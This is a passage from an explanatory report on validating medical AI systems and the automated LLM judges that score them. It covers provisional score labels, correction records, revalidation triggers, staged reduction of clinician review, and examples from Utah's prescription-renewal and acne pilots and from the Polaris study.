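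A dispute in Utah shows how another safeguard can change the balance. The state is running a pilot in which an AI from Doctronic renews prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) answers a 20 April letter from 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board. News From The States reports that the board wanted the pilot suspended, and that the state refused because a practitioner still had to approve each renewal. The state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, although outside testers had found that the system might be vulnerable to deliberate misuse.

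The state's reasoning is sound if practitioners actually check each renewal before it reaches the patient, because suspending the pilot would then prevent little harm. But reviewers often accept a machine's mistakes, so the state would need evidence that these practitioners catch bad renewals. The same warning would be a much stronger reason to suspend the pilot once practitioners no longer approved each renewal first.

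#### Development scores and published rankings

Developers can use unconfirmed scores freely while trying out new versions. A wrong score usually wastes an experiment, and waiting a week for clinicians to confirm the scores after every small change would stop most of the work.

When developers pick the version with the highest score from the automated judge, that score is likely to be too high. Suppose they try 20 versions, each with a true pass rate of 72%, and the judge scores each on a different random set of 200 replies. By chance alone, the highest score will be about six points above the true rate on average. The developers may also have selected for whatever the judge wrongly rewards, such as length. Before the development team shares the winning score with anyone else, clinicians should check that version on new items.

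Published rankings deserve more caution. Hospitals may choose a product based on a ranking, and a later correction won't reach everyone who copied the original figures. Publishing a ranking a few weeks sooner seldom benefits patients. The publisher should normally hold the ranking until clinicians have checked a random sample from each system, or publish it as provisional without declaring a winner.

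Pakull and colleagues are somewhat more permissive. They think a judge with a known bias may still rank versions of a model consistently within a fixed procedure, if the evaluator reports the bias with the scores. This works only if the bias affects every version about equally, which the evaluator has to check. That condition did not hold in their own comparison of discharge summaries, where every judge favoured the AI-written text. They warn that when a comparison includes human answers, rankings based on such judges' votes will make AI systems look better than they are.

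They also accept judges as a first screen before clinicians' review, but reject them as the only evaluator of a system in clinical use, partly because the judges missed serious errors in letters.

### Provisional scores and corrections

A provisional label should tell readers what they can safely do with the score. "Preliminary" is too vague. For the Mayo batch, a useful label might read:

*71.1% of 1,285 replies passed by an automated judge. Physicians have reviewed none of them. Do not use for launch decisions. Review of a random 200 due by 14 January.*

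People tend to drop footnotes when they copy a number into a slide, so the warning should be part of the number, as in "71.1% (unconfirmed)". The label also needs an expiry date. If the review hasn't happened by then, the evaluator should withdraw the score or publicly set a new date. Otherwise a provisional score can stay in use for years, and nobody has a reason to finish the review.

When the review is complete, the evaluator should publish the result whether or not it is flattering. In the earlier example, 200 reviews of the Mayo batch raised the total from 71.1% to 72.6%, with an interval of roughly 69% to 76%. If the hospital requires at least 70%, both the provisional and corrected scores meet the requirement, but the interval extends below 70%, so the review hasn't established that the assistant is good enough.

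When review changes a released score, the old figure should remain visible beside the new one, with the date and the reason for the change. Anyone who has already used the score for a decision should hear about the correction directly. A mistake in an item score matters most if someone acted on it. If the automated judge passed a dangerous reply and a clinician later fails it, somebody may have to contact the patient as well as correct the record.

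Some disagreements need a clearer rubric more than a corrected score. In *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, the physician who checked 200 cases disagreed with the automated evaluator on about seven. Most of these disagreements were over how specific a diagnosis was, such as "pneumonia" versus "possible lung infection or tumor progression". Counting every disagreement as a plain error would exaggerate how unreliable the scores were.

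### What to record

A hospital can correct old scores only if it knows how it produced them. If a reviewer discovers that the judge's instructions contained an outdated dose limit, the hospital has to find every score produced with those instructions, including any that a clinician accepted.

The record for each automated score should identify the item, the judge's exact model version, its full instructions, its settings and the time. Collaco and colleagues, for example, report the model, the date they accessed it, its limits on output and reasoning, and a temperature of zero, which makes a model's answers less random. They also publish the complete prompt.

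Pakull and colleagues show why the settings matter by running each judge with three random seeds, the numbers that start a model's random choices. On pass-or-fail questions, the average per-item disagreement rate between runs was 6.5% to 10.3%, depending on the judge. An auditor who reruns a disputed item without the original seed may get a different verdict and be unable to tell whether someone changed the judge.

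Pakull and colleagues propose storing the judge's verdicts in hospitals' own record systems, each with the model identifier, prompt configuration, seed and timestamp. They would use the Provenance resource, which records where a piece of information came from. It is part of FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard format that many of these systems use to exchange data. An auditor could then trace a score to the patient encounter behind it, and a hospital could compare results across departments.

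This is attractive because it avoids a separate log that nobody maintains, but a clinician who opens a patient's record might mistake an automated "accurate" for a colleague's opinion. The fields they list describe only the judge, so a hospital would have to add fields for whether a person has confirmed the verdict, who that person was and what they decided. The hospital should probably also keep unconfirmed verdicts off the screens that clinicians use for care.

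For the human review, the evaluator should record:

- the share of items reviewed, and how someone chose them
- each reviewer's verdict before and after seeing the judge's score, with a reason
- overrides in each direction, from pass to fail and from fail to pass
- results on planted errors
- items that reviewers left unresolved

Passing and failing scores need separate override rates because a combined rate can hide the higher one. The Mayo physicians agreed with 93.4% of the judge's scores overall, but with 96.2% of its passing scores and only 86.6% of its failing ones.

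Utah has similar reporting requirements for its prescription-renewal pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires monthly reports on how many renewals the AI accepted and denied, how many of each a physician reviewed, and how often the physician agreed in each group. The company must also supply excerpts from a random sample of successful and unsuccessful cases and report any complaint or harm it learns of. An evaluator could use the same headings to report on scores. The random excerpts are especially useful because they let an outsider check some of the work instead of relying on the company's percentages.

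### When to validate the judge again

An evaluator can't assume that a sensible edit to a judge is harmless, because small changes can have large effects. In the Essen audit, adding the same examples made one Qwen model catch fewer of the serious errors in letters and another catch 16.7 percentage points more. No type of instruction improved every model, or improved any model in all three scoring formats.

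| What changed | What to do before relying on new scores |
|---|---|
| The judge's model, instructions, examples or settings | Rerun it on items that clinicians have already labelled, then check a new random sample |
| The rubric or the scoring format | Have clinicians label items under the new rules |
| The assistant's model, instructions or source documents | Have clinicians review a random sample of its new replies |
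| The language, specialty or patient group | Review a sample from the new group and report it separately |
| Clinical guidance | Recheck the older verdicts that the new guidance affects |

As a first check, the hospital could run a new judge on all 1,285 Mayo exchanges for at most $160 and see within a day whether it missed more or fewer failures than the previous 35. The hospital would need no new clinician time until the judge had passed this check. It would then have to test the judge on a new random sample, because developers may have tuned it to those same exchanges.

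A change to the assistant costs more to review because clinicians have never seen its new replies. At the earlier rates, reviewing 200 of them takes $1,800 and 33 hours. A hospital that updates its assistant every week can't afford that each time. It could group minor updates and do a full check once a month, as long as any update that affects medication or emergency advice gets its own review first.

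Collaco and colleagues want future studies to test whether their judge remains stable after model updates and across repeated runs. Until then, the Mayo results support only the combination of model, instructions and evidence that the team tested. An evaluator should also keep checking a small random sample even when nothing appears to have changed, since a provider may alter a model without announcing it.

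### Reducing review over time

Hospitals will want to review less as they gain confidence in a judge. Utah's acne pilot, run by Nolla Health, offers a model for reducing review in stages, although it concerns prescriptions rather than scores. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), physicians approve each prescription for the first 100 patients, review prescriptions daily after they are issued for the next 500, and then review a weekly sample.

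The limits on the AI make this more reasonable. It can choose only from treatments people have already approved, and it doesn't treat severe acne or prescribe oral drugs. A mistake with an acne cream is usually less serious than one with a blood thinner, and there is more time to reverse it. An evaluator could similarly relax review first on criteria such as clarity, and much later on medication safety.

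A hundred cases are enough to reveal common faults but not rare ones. If physicians find no serious error in 100 prescriptions, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. If they find none in 600, it could still be as high as 0.5%. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in real cases, but if they disagree with four of the first 100, the true rate of disagreement could be anywhere from about 1% to 10%.

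It is safer to reduce review based on results than on a count. A hospital might keep reading every passing score from an automated judge until 300 random checks have found no missed failures, which would support a 1% limit on such failures. At the earlier rates, these checks would cost about $2,750 and take about 50 hours. The Mayo judge would almost certainly fail the test, because 3.8% of its passing scores were wrong. The hospital would then have to improve the judge, continue the full review or openly accept a higher error rate.

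A decision to review less also needs independent approval. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires Nolla to follow its proposal and safety protocol, and any amendment needs written approval signed by all the parties. A developer who wants fewer reviews shortly before a launch should need similar approval.

Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) objects that staged pilots make human review episodic instead of continuous. The objection is reasonable, because a small weekly sample can miss a new fault for a long time. If a hospital checks 30 random passing scores a week and an update makes 5% of them wrong, the hospital has a 79% chance of finding at least one mistake in the first week. If only 1% are wrong, the chance is 26%. The hospital can improve those odds by returning to full review after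 every major update and any serious missed failure, and it should never reduce the random sample to zero.

#### Using reviewers in tiers

A hospital can also lower the cost of review by reserving physicians for the hardest cases. *Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)* describes a project in which nurses first reviewed any possible error that someone flagged, and physicians decided the cases that needed further judgement. The project involved 5,969 nurses and 265 physicians and covered more than 307,000 calls with Polaris, an AI agent that educates patients, follows up with them and handles administrative tasks.

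This could save most of the physicians' time on the 372 failing Mayo scores. If nurses settled 80% of them and referred the rest, physicians would read about 74 replies in 12 hours instead of 372 in 62. The physicians should also check a random sample of what the nurses settled, since otherwise nobody would discover a type of error that nurses tend to accept.

The study reports that correct medical advice rose from about 80% in an early version of Polaris to 99.38% in version 3.0. Hippocratic AI makes Polaris and employs the study's authors, so it had an interest in a good result. The figures measure the agent's performance and don't show how often nurses and physicians would have reached the same verdict. Few hospitals could review calls on this scale. Having one clinician review each of the 307,000 calls at the Rwandan price would cost about $2.8 million.

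A good general trend is not enough reason to relax review. Between versions 1.0 and 2.0, the share of calls with wrong advice that could cause minor harm fell from 1.32% to 0.13%, but the share that raised concerns about severe harm rose from 0.06% to 0.10%, before falling to 0.00% in version 3.0. A hospital that tracked only the minor-harm figure, or the overall share of correct advice, would have cut back its review while the most serious errors were becoming more common.
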